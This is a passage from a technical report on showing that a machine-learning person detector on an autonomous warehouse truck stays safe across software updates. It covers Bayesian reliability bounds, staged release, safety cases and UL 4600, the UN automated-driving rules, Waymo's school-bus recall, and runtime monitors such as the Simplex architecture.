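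| Simulation | Simulated inputs cause the same errors as real ones | The simulator leaves out whatever confuses the network |
| Shadow running | Somebody can establish the right answer afterwards | The active version's reaction hides what would have happened |
| Staged release | The first sites resemble the others, and failures come to light quickly | Failures are too rare for a few trucks, or occur only at later sites |

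### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can rarely justify a complete one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below a certain value. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among those that fit this statement.

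Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND problem. If an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the car must drive 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it is at least as safe as they are. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the car must drive 476 million.

They then supposed that the manufacturer replaces version A with version B after those 69 million miles. The first two columns below give their results. The third converts them to the truck's case, using the truck's limit of one failure in a million hours and the same 90% confidence that version A is a hundred times better than required. On these assumptions, version A must have run for about 750,000 hours without a failure before version B replaces it.

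| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further failure-free miles for the car | Further failure-free hours for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 207,000, or one month |
| 80% | 170 million | 1.85 million, or almost nine months |

At 99% confidence, a monthly version would barely accumulate enough hours. But the first version would need three and a half months in service, and the test results of Kurzidem and colleagues hardly justify the initial 90% confidence. The 99% would also be hard to establish, because a test with 10,000 people can't show that the new version makes no more of the errors that affect one person in ten million. And if each of twelve updates has a 1% chance of making the detector worse, there is only an 89% chance that none of them does.

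In the 80% case, version B needs more miles than version A needed from scratch, which seems paradoxical. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had a strong belief about the safety of version A but only a weaker, comparative belief about version B. More experience with version A can even count against version B, because a spotless record over a very long distance also fits the possibility that version A was nearly perfect and version B is not.

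The method also works when the surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer traffic. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of the winter traffic and 9% of the summer traffic, which supports 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The manufacturer of a truck that moves into a cold store could hardly claim that the new conditions are no worse, because the truck goes from warm to cold. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

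If the detector misses someone and the manufacturer retrains it, it is more conservative to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the fix changed nothing, than to restart the count at zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright that supports this approach. Restarting may seem strict, but it deletes the failure from the record.

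### How detailed the records need to be

Salako and Muhammad mainly study missing detail in operating records. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. Some logs record the type of each failure, while others record only the number of failures. For each kind of log, they derived the lowest confidence in the monitor's total error rate that an assessor could justify, both for an assessor who can put a minimum on the probability of each type of failure and for one who can do so only for the total probability.

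In the paper's numerical example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions, and then needs 95% confidence in a limit on the error rate. The missing detail makes no difference as long as no failures occur, but it makes a very large difference if a single failure follows about 900 billion correct decisions.

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed to regain 95% confidence |
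|---|---|
| Only the number of failures | About 10 billion |
| The type of each failure, with a minimum probability for each type | About 10 trillion |
| The type of each failure, with a minimum only for the total | No number is enough |

In the last case, the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds of error. A single error of that kind would then prove that the monitor is not good. If the assessor instead assumes that even a good monitor has a tiny minimum probability of each kind of error, a single error is very surprising but not proof, so confidence can recover, though slowly.

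The less detailed log thus gives the more favourable result, even though the method is designed to be conservative. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest result. If the truck's log contains two unspecified detector errors, the assessor would run the calculation for two missed people, for two needless stops, and for one of each.

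The example uses invented numbers instead of fleet data and assumes that every recorded failure is labeled correctly. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant updates or changes in the environment. The truck's manufacturer could apply those results within a single month, but would need something like the comparison of versions A and B to carry them into the next month.

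### Replay and simulation

The manufacturer can easily replay all its old recordings through each new version of the detector. To reduce labelling, it can also use *back-to-back testing*, comparing two versions on the same images and having people check only the disagreements. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that versions trained on the same data may not be independent enough for this. If both versions miss the same kneeling worker, their outputs match, so nobody checks the image.

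When each test has to be driven in a simulator, rerunning all of them after an update can take too long. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026), Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues examined cruise control and lane keeping in seven simulated vehicles. Their 224 tests take 59 hours to run. The software passed them all at first. The researchers then applied five updates, most of which weakened it, for instance by limiting the cruise control to a tenth of its braking force.

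To save time, Bombarda and colleagues used the safety margins from before the update to choose which vehicles to retest. If all seven vehicles had similar margins in a driving scenario, the team retested only the one with the smallest margin and applied its result to the other six. At the most time-saving setting, this cut testing by 26% to 30%. It missed between 0% and 68% of failing tests, depending on the update. The highest share, 17 of 25, came after an update that made the lane-keeping software plan 7 steps ahead instead of 30.

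The method assumes that cases with small margins before an update will still be the critical ones afterwards. The controllers here were conventional, and the changes to them were small and describable. Retraining a network can move its weak points anywhere, so the assumption is even less reliable for the truck's detector.

Simulation can supply scenes that are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of the truck, and it provides the correct answer for every image. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends a risk assessment of the simulator itself and evidence that its results match physical tests. The manufacturer may have to repeat this comparison after an update, because the new version could have learned to rely on something an older simulator did not reproduce, such as reflections from a wet floor.

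### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the new detector processes live images on the trucks while the old one still controls the brakes. This adds no risk to anyone, provided the new detector does not slow down the old one. A month of shadow running and a month in service would give each version about 417,000 hours, enough for a limit of about 7 failures per million hours.

It can be hard to tell which version was right. If the old detector stops the truck and the new one detects nobody, the video may show whether someone was there. For a network that predicts whether the truck is about to hit someone, the video may not be enough, because the stop changed what happened next. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts then have to work out what would have happened if the truck had not braked, and the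 answer depends on their model of how people move.

Eventually the new version has to control real products. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use can resolve the remaining uncertainty, but that uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use. The usual response is staged release, in which each failure-free stage supports a slightly larger next one. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider this "confidence bootstrapping" inevitable and offer a way to limit the risk during the process.

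Suppose the manufacturer installs a new detector on ten trucks for a week, and they log about 960 hours. If the detector never fails in that time, the trial supports an upper limit of about 3 failures per 1,000 hours. That is almost no evidence that the detector meets the SIL 2 requirement, but the trial can still expose a disastrous update. If the new version fails on average once per 1,000 hours, the trial has a 62% chance of producing at least one failure. On the whole fleet, the same version would fail about 48 times in a week.

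Nobody has a formula for deciding when to move to the next stage. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several self-driving companies, found that they rely on measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement instead of a universal threshold.

A staged rollout also leaves less time for running each version on the full fleet. If a monthly version runs on ten trucks for one week, on 100 for the next and on all 500 for the rest of the month, it accumulates only about 123,000 hours, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1.4 to 2.4 failures per 100,000 hours. Releasing a version every three months with the same stages would give about 540,000 hours and lower the limit to about 0.6. However, if the detector misses workers, they would wait up to three months for a routine correction.

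## Safety cases and monitoring in service

By the end of a staged release, the truck's manufacturer has test reports, a hardware calculation, fleet records and a list of hazards. No single one of these shows that the truck is safe, so a safety case connects them in an argument that an assessor can check. Monitoring in service helps to show whether the argument still holds after the truck is sold.

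### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A *claim* in a safety case is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector misses at most one person in ten million". *Evidence* is a test report, an analysis or a field record. The *argument* is the reason why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. Engineers often draw the structure as a tree with the main claim at the top.

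Some safety cases also record doubts, called *defeaters*. A defeater can show that a claim is false, as when a truck hits someone its software should have detected. It can also show that the evidence no longer supports the claim, even though the claim may still be true. Developers have to refute each defeater, change the product, or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

The main claim for the warehouse truck could be that, in a dry, heated warehouse, a truck running version 12 of the detector seriously injures at most one person per 100 million hours. Five smaller claims support it. The last two columns show what happens to these claims if the manufacturer retrains the detector or the warehouse gives its staff new work clothing.

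| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Detector retrained | New work clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most one person in ten million | Test images, simulation, fleet records | Even a perfect score on 10,000 people supports a limit of only about 3 in 10,000 | Loses its support | May be false |
| At most four people an hour enter the truck's path | Two weeks of video | Stocktaking may bring more people | Holds | Holds |
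| The hardware fails dangerously at most 6 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour | Failure rates of the parts | Vibration may shorten the camera's life | Holds | Holds |
| The truck stops within 1.3 seconds of capturing an image | Brake tests, timing on the chip | Dust on the floor may lengthen braking | Timing needs a new measurement | Holds |
| At most one failure in 100 seriously injures someone | Bumper tests, observation of workers | People whom the detector misses may be less alert | Holds if the new version misses similar people | Holds |

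The argument is mostly the earlier SIL 2 calculation in reverse. Dangerous misses and hardware failures add up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, and if one in 100 seriously injures someone, the serious injury rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The timing claim is necessary because a detection that comes too late is as bad as a miss.

Most of the claims in the table still hold after both changes, but either change is enough to invalidate the main claim, because the calculation needs all five claims. The manufacturer knows the date of every update and can reopen the affected claims in advance, but it may not hear about the new clothing. The route optimiser's shortcut past the packing tables would invalidate the claim about four people an hour, again without any change to the detector.

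The doubt in the first row is serious enough for the safety case to fail even before any change, because the tests fall short of the claim by a factor of about 3,000. Recording the gap makes it hard to overlook but does not close it. A competent assessor would send the case back or ask for barriers that reduce the truck's dependence on the detector.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, especially driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case for the complete product, including its maintenance and how people behave around it. The standard contains long lists of topics and known pitfalls that the safety case has to address, but it sets no maximum accident rate or minimum test distance.

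The topics have four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. Manufacturers must always address mandatory topics and may omit a required topic only if it does not apply to the product. They may omit a highly recommended topic if they give a reason, and recommended topics are optional. For example, if a topic concerns people the sensors might miss, the truck's manufacturer must address kneeling workers or explain why no one would kneel in the aisles.

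An assessor who is independent of the development team, though not necessarily of the company, checks whether the safety case covers these topics, traces its claims to their evidence, and looks for unsound steps in the argument. A positive result means that the safety case meets UL 4600. It does not measure the product's safety, for which the manufacturer remains responsible.

### Linking field data to claims

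Under UL 4600, manufacturers should keep the safety case up to date throughout the product's life, using *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case, unlike an ordinary performance figure such as pallets moved per hour. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the manufacturer has to treat the claim as false until it has found the cause.

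An obvious indicator for the claim about missed people is the number of times a bumper touches someone the detector missed. If the claim is true and nine out of ten missed people step aside, the whole fleet should record one such contact in ten years, so a single contact is a good reason to reopen the claim. But the indicator reacts slowly. A new version a hundred times worse than claimed would still have a 43% chance of going a month without any contact.

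The manufacturer therefore also needs *leading indicators*, which measure events that come before harm. One candidate is late detection, when the detector first recognises a person less than the necessary 3.7 metres away. The fleet encounters about 28,000 people a day. If one in 1,000 detections is normally late, there would be about 28 late detections a day, and a jump to 56 would stand out immediately.

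If new clothing at one warehouse delayed detections, the fleet's total would barely change, so the manufacturer has to count late detections at each site separately. A site with ten trucks would normally have about 17 a month, and it might take several weeks to notice that the number had doubled. The count also leaves out people whom the detector never recognises.

A European Commission working paper tested whether two such measurements predict harm, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 dataset. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the results. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that in a random pair of one crash and one normal stretch of driving, it indicated more danger for the crash 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

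This is encouraging, but the data come from human drivers, and an automated system may crash in situations that look ordinary by these measures. Crashes are also so rare that a threshold low enough to catch most of them could produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Can a safety case justify a decision already made?

Someone who has already decided to sell a product can usually find arguments that it is safe. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that companies have often written the safety case near the end of development, and that engineers sometimes use Goal Structuring Notation, a popular way of drawing safety cases, to document decisions after the fact.

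The best-known example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades. They presented the work as complete when more than 40% of the hazards they had identified were still open.

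Independent assessment is the usual reply to this objection, but it helps only if the assessor has the time to follow the argument, the expertise to question it, and the power to refuse approval. An assessor who sees the truck's safety case a week before the launch may lack all three. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and the review criticised the adviser for endorsing the work without reading it properly.

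Another reply is to make developers search for reasons why their claims might be false. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, builds this search into the safety case. As Chen and colleagues explain, it aims for confidence that no credible new information would overturn. It also limits arguments to five kinds of step, which the truck's manufacturer could use as follows:

| Step | Use in the truck's safety case |
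|---|---|
| Concretion: make a vague claim specific | "Safe" becomes "at most one serious injury per 100 million hours" |
| Substitution: replace a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | "Few misses in the warehouse" becomes "few misses in the test images" |
| Decomposition: split a claim into simpler ones | Detector, hardware, braking and surroundings |
| Calculation: derive a claim from numbers | Multiply and add the failure rates |
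| Evidence incorporation: connect a claim to data | Attach the test report |

*Side claims* justify the individual steps in the argument. For the substitution, the side claim is that the test images resemble the warehouse. Drift makes this claim false. In a conventional safety case, the same assumption might appear only in the introduction to a test report, where people would be unlikely to recheck it after the staff get new clothing.

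The method still depends on people thinking of the right doubts. Chen and colleagues try to make this search more systematic by dividing development into requirements, verification and validation, and the time after release. In each phase, they consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and the environment. Using this grid, the truck's developers should think to ask how they will measure dirt on the lens, but they would still have to realize on their own that workers kneel to tie their shoes.

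Chen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias and handling defeaters in practice remain problems. It would probably help if people who do not benefit from the launch searched for defeaters, and if the assessor could add defeaters that the manufacturer cannot delete. An assessor should be suspicious of an argument whose defeaters are all trivial.

### Safety cases that update themselves

A large safety case can have hundreds of claims, so updating it by hand every month takes a lot of work. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which are linked to data from the product in use. Developers identify the most important assumptions, monitor them, analyse how the data affect the safety argument, and respond by changing the product or the safety case.

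For the truck, software could mark the claim about missed people as doubtful as soon as late detections doubled at one site. It would then follow the argument up to the main claim, mark that claim as unsupported at the site, and alert an engineer. The manufacturer could also have the trucks there slow down automatically. These steps are much easier to automate than rewriting the argument, which requires judging why the old one failed.

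Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. Denney, Pai and others applied the idea to an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the runway centreline while taxiing, with confidence in the system recalculated during operation. Chen and colleagues put their claims and evidence into spreadsheets, which software is meant to turn into the finished diagrams. They also write that without integrated automation, Assurance 2.0 has difficulty keeping up with fast software development. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public example of a regulator relying on a safety case that updates itself without human review.

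Even when a safety case is well connected to its indicators, the software can flag only changes that those indicators measure. If a warehouse fits lower shelves and people kneel more often, the software will not reopen the relevant claim unless someone is counting how many people kneel. If a truck retrained itself every night, the software could only report that version 12, which the main claim names, was no longer in use.

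### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles, a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation (GTR). The two have largely the same technical content but different legal effects. The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement and the GTR under a 1998 agreement (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

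| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| How it takes effect | National authorities approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals | Each country starts a process to bring it into national law |
| Status in December 2026 | Adopted by the forum, but not yet in force | Established by the vote in June |

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object. That date is the end of the six-month objection period set out in the notice by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. Some reports are misleading about the date, including Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, which gave an expected wait of about a month.

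The GTR needs no such period, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. A country that cannot adopt it has to explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The United States is also updating its own voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, so it does not apply to the warehouse truck, but its approach would suit the truck. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (session records reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026).

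#### Safety management, safety case and tests

The manufacturer needs a *safety management system*, the procedures and responsibilities it uses to control risk. UN News (2026) reports that this must cover the driving system's full life cycle and pass an audit. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs lists what an authority should look for in the safety policy, such as clear responsibilities, evidence of commitment, and ways to involve staff in safety. Such an audit provides little evidence of whether a car recognises pedestrians, but its result can remain valid when the software changes, which is rarely true of a test result.

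The safety case has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under the proposed guidance, this driver is a general comparison. Manufacturers can choose how to apply it, and no method is presumed better than another. One company could compare its vehicles' crash rate with that of selected drivers, while another could calculate how an attentive driver would brake in each scenario. This flexibility makes sense for a new technology, but it will make safety cases hard to compare.

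The GTR requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real traffic, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Simulators must meet credibility criteria, and a June 2026 proposal in the same source would require manufacturers to document each simulator's limitations. Authorities can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers these tests and sets explanations and examples beside the regulatory text. A later version went to the UN forum in November 2026.

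In October, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment, and some assessments have no corresponding requirement. Until the drafters fix this, two authorities could reasonably examine the same safety case in different ways.

#### Monitoring and reporting

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes. The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would count degraded performance within the stated operating conditions as an occurrence if it is beyond the expected variability or creates an unreasonable risk. This could cover drift before it causes a crash, if the manufacturer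 has defined the expected variability and measures it.

The definition of a *mitigated risk condition* also leaves a gap. A vehicle that cannot continue must reach this condition, usually a controlled stop, and the manufacturer must report a failure to do so. SAE International pointed out in April 2026, in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that this reporting requirement does not cover a vehicle that stops in an unsafe place. A manufacturer might therefore not have to report a car that made a controlled stop on a railway crossing, although another reporting requirement could still apply.

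The European Commission's October 2026 proposals to tighten the system include measurable thresholds for reportable events, leading safety performance indicators and a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. They also include an explicit path from field findings to corrective action and review of the approval. That path would matter most for products that change, because their old approval stays in place if a report leads to no decision.

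#### Software changes and learning

The first version of the rules leaves much of the detail on software changes to other instruments, chiefly UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates. In May 2026, the drafting group's list of further work included "system updates and thresholds", according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The safety case must still describe the vehicle on the road, so a manufacturer that changes the driving software must check which claims the change affects.

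Learning in use receives even less attention. NHTSA's outline of the draft GTR lists six groups of provisions, none of them specific to machine learning. In practice, requiring the safety case to match the vehicle probably rules out open-ended learning but allows bounded adaptation.

Future rules may address *end-to-end systems*, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. Japan proposed examining these systems in October 2026 because investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or find its cause. Such a model also makes a safety case harder to divide into parts, because it has no separate detector whose missed detections a claim could limit.

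The Netherlands proposes an AI management system in which audited company procedures would control data, model development, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), updated models would not need to be approved again. This would suit monthly releases, but it relies heavily on the procedures. An audit of the training process would not reveal negative flips like those in Ricci and colleagues' image classifier. The plan would be more convincing if the procedures required tests on old, difficult cases before every release.

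Supplier changes could also become more complicated. British officials are considering separate approval for automated driving systems that a supplier sells to several carmakers. This would avoid repeated assessments, but the officials warn that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the amendments would come in at least two rounds under the mandate requested for the drafting group, with the final drafts due by January 2029.

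### Waymo's school-bus recall

A recall by the American robotaxi company Waymo shows how field data can contradict a specific claim about an automated vehicle. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district, using cameras on its buses, had counted 19 similar violations by late November.

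By 17 November, Waymo had sent its cars new software meant to make them respond correctly to stopped buses, and in December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles for the earlier version. But the district reported more violations after the update, including some after the recall. By the time the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026, the total in Austin had passed 20.

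No child was hurt in these incidents, so an indicator based on injuries would not have detected them. Waymo responded to criticism by citing its low rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians. That rate may support a claim about overall safety, but it does not support the claim that the cars stop for school buses. A suitable indicator for that claim would count every illegal pass, with a threshold of one. The bus cameras also provided evidence independent of the cars' software, which might not detect an illegal pass if it had misread the stop arm.

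The violation rate also determines how long it takes to confirm a repair. Nineteen violations in about 13 weeks is roughly 1.5 a week. If violations occurred independently at that rate, 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all would require two school weeks without a violation, and the same confidence that it had fallen to a tenth would require about 20. Waymo could test new software on recordings of the known incidents within hours, but those tests cover only the situations in which its cars have already failed.

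## Runtime monitors and fixed limits on a learning component

Fleet data can show that a claim was wrong, but often only after trucks have failed to detect several people. A runtime monitor operates in the truck and has about a second to prevent an individual accident. It may also free the manufacturer from having to prove the hardest claim in the safety case, that the detector misses at most one person in ten million. If a simple monitor and a simple fallback can prevent the harm whatever the detector does, the manufacturer can certify both by ordinary methods and retrain the detector every month without having to justify the safety claim again.

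### The Simplex architecture

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow one sorts correctly, but the fast one is too complex for a proof. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items, and then check that the result is in order, which is quicker than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore always correct, even if the fast program has faults.

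Commands to a machine are harder to check, because nobody may know the correct steering angle, for example. The *Simplex architecture* instead checks whether a simpler controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. The *advanced controller* does the normal work and may contain neural networks, while the *baseline controller* is simple enough to verify. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the baseline controller provably keeps the machine safe. The *switching logic* hands control to the baseline controller when the machine is about to leave that region.

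Suppose a neural network drives the truck towards a stationary obstacle, and the baseline controller can only brake. At v metres per second, the truck travels 0.3v metres before braking starts and v²/4 metres while braking. The recoverable region therefore contains every state in which the obstacle is more than 0.3v + v²/4 metres away. This distance is 1.6 metres at full speed and 0.55 metres at half speed. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, it must also allow for the 0.2 metres the truck can travel between checks.

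*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes switching logic that can return control to the advanced controller once the system is safe and stable again. The limits for taking and returning control should differ by a clear margin, because a truck that brakes at 1.8 metres and drives on at 1.81 would repeatedly stop and start behind a slow pallet cart. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also describes *shielding*, which rejects or modifies individual commands but leaves the advanced controller in charge. A shield might slow the truck near an obstacle instead of stopping it.

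Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, and its normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can stabilise.

Maderbacher and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds if developers merely assume that the baseline controller is correct. It also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the simple part. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put both parts on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a program that gives each its own memory and processor time. They tested this design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. For the rover, where the dangers were hard to express as equations, the monitor used limits on speed and distance. The design can also switch to the fallback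 if the network's output arrives too late.

Deadlines also matter for the backup controller. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026), existing methods for designing one do not account for how soon it must correct the machine's course.

The recoverable region can also become invalid over time. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that Simplex may fail when physical damage changes how a machine behaves. If a wet floor halves the truck's deceleration, its braking distance from full speed doubles to 2 metres, and the monitor will switch too late even though its software is unchanged.

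### Four kinds of monitor

| What the monitor checks | Decision rule | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits on outputs | Block or replace a command outside a fixed range | Milliseconds, plus the machine's response time | The harmful command is within the range |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Raise an alarm if an image differs too much from the training images | About one frame | The detector misses somebody in an ordinary image |
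| Drift over time | Raise an alarm if recent data differ from a reference period | Hours to weeks | The alarm comes after the first accident |
| Violated formal rules | Raise an alarm if a sequence of outputs breaks a written rule | The length of the rule's time window | No rule covers the mistake |

**Output limits** are the easiest to verify. A speed limiter set to 2 metres per second detects every faster command and raises no false alarms at permitted speeds, but it won't stop a truck from driving into someone at 1.5 metres per second. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 calls a supervisor that enforces such limits a "safety cage" and warns that simple limits can leave the AI doing little more than copying the limiter. It adds that limits must account for momentum, because a machine may keep moving into danger after the fallback takes over.

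Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs do not directly predict failures, because a person detector can work well on a strange image and fail on a familiar one. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore trained a monitor to predict when the detector would miss people. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose image model and rejects the image if they disagree. On everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three conventional methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs reached only about 65%. On drawings, bad-weather photographs and other unusual images, however, the new monitor averaged 34.2%, barely above one conventional method's 32.8%.

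*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reports how many false alarms a stricter setting would cause. Its monitor watches a network that detects road users in laser-scanner data, and uses several successive frames to decide whether the network has missed any in the corridor ahead. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor raised false alarms on 76% of the frames without one. At 99%, every version tested raised false alarms on 92% to 95% of them. The calculation takes only about a millisecond. The corridor was 50 metres long, so a truck that needs to look only a few metres ahead may have an easier task, but these figures are far from practical. The paper presents the monitor as an additional signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

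**Drift monitors** compare groups of observations, so they take time to detect a change. Suppose that 5% of the people the truck detects normally score only just above the alarm threshold, and new work clothing raises this to 10%. To detect the change with 95% probability and a 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor needs observations of roughly 400 people. At four people an hour, that takes one truck 100 hours, or about a week. Ten trucks that pool their data need a day at most. Because the alarm does not concern any particular person, the sensible response is to lower the speed limit at that site and investigate.

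Such alarms can be unreliable. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares detectors of abnormal conditions for systems trained by reinforcement learning. When set to find 95% of the abnormal cases, one detector had an average false-alarm rate of 38%, ranging from 1% to 88% across nine kinds of anomaly. The researchers introduced these anomalies deliberately, so the figures are only a rough guide to gradual change in a warehouse.

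**Formal rules** describe correct behaviour over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built a framework called FAME that automatically turns such rules into monitoring software. In their example, once the network has classified something as a pedestrian within 30 metres of a car, its confidence must be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while the pedestrian stays in that area. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the computing time of the network it watched.

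In 100 difficult simulated drives, with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

In both missed cases, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose an additional rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. In a simulator, the software has a record of which objects are real pedestrians, but a monitor in a car does not, so it could not apply this rule without another source of information. The original rule has a similar gap, because it detects a pedestrian who disappears from the network's output but not a kneeling worker whom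 the network never recognised.

A rule that needs one second of data would also increase the necessary detection distance from 3.7 metres to 7.3, because the truck and a person walking towards it approach each other at 3.6 metres per second.

Yang and Wang suggest that an ASIL B monitor could support an unverified network in an ASIL D function. This seems too lenient, because when developers split an ASIL D requirement under ISO 26262 and build the monitor to ASIL B, the network must also meet ASIL B. For the safety claim not to depend on the network at all, the monitor and fallback must meet ASIL D themselves.

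Retraining the detector does not affect a speed limiter, but a rule about confidence scores needs checking, because the new version may score people differently. The monitors of Zimmermann and Yatbaz and their colleagues learned from the internal signals and mistakes of one detector, so the manufacturer would have to retrain and retest them every month. They are therefore a poor basis for a safety claim that is meant to hold after updates.

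### How much risk a monitor leaves

Suppose the truck's detector dangerously misses someone once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor independently catches 99% of these misses. That leaves one dangerous miss in 100,000 hours, or 25 a year across the fleet, which is ten times the SIL 2 limit of one in a million hours. To reach the limit, the monitor would have to catch 99.9%, and more once the hardware failures are included. If it caught 29 out of 31, as FAME did, the rate of dangerous misses would be about 65 times the limit.

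Assuming that the detector and monitor fail independently usually makes the result look better than it is. For example, dirt on the lens can blind both the detector and a monitor that uses the same camera. Let c be the share of the detector's misses whose cause also disables the monitor. If the monitor catches 99% of the other misses, the rate of uncaught misses is 10⁻³ × (c + 0.01 × (1 − c)) per hour. The values of c below are invented, but they show how quickly shared causes dominate this rate.

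| Monitor | Misses with a shared cause | Remaining dangerous misses per hour | In the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | None | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 25 a year |
| Distance scanner | 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 27 a year |
| Second camera network | 20% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 520 a year |

Improving the second camera network would hardly help. Even if it caught every miss without a shared cause, 500 a year would remain.

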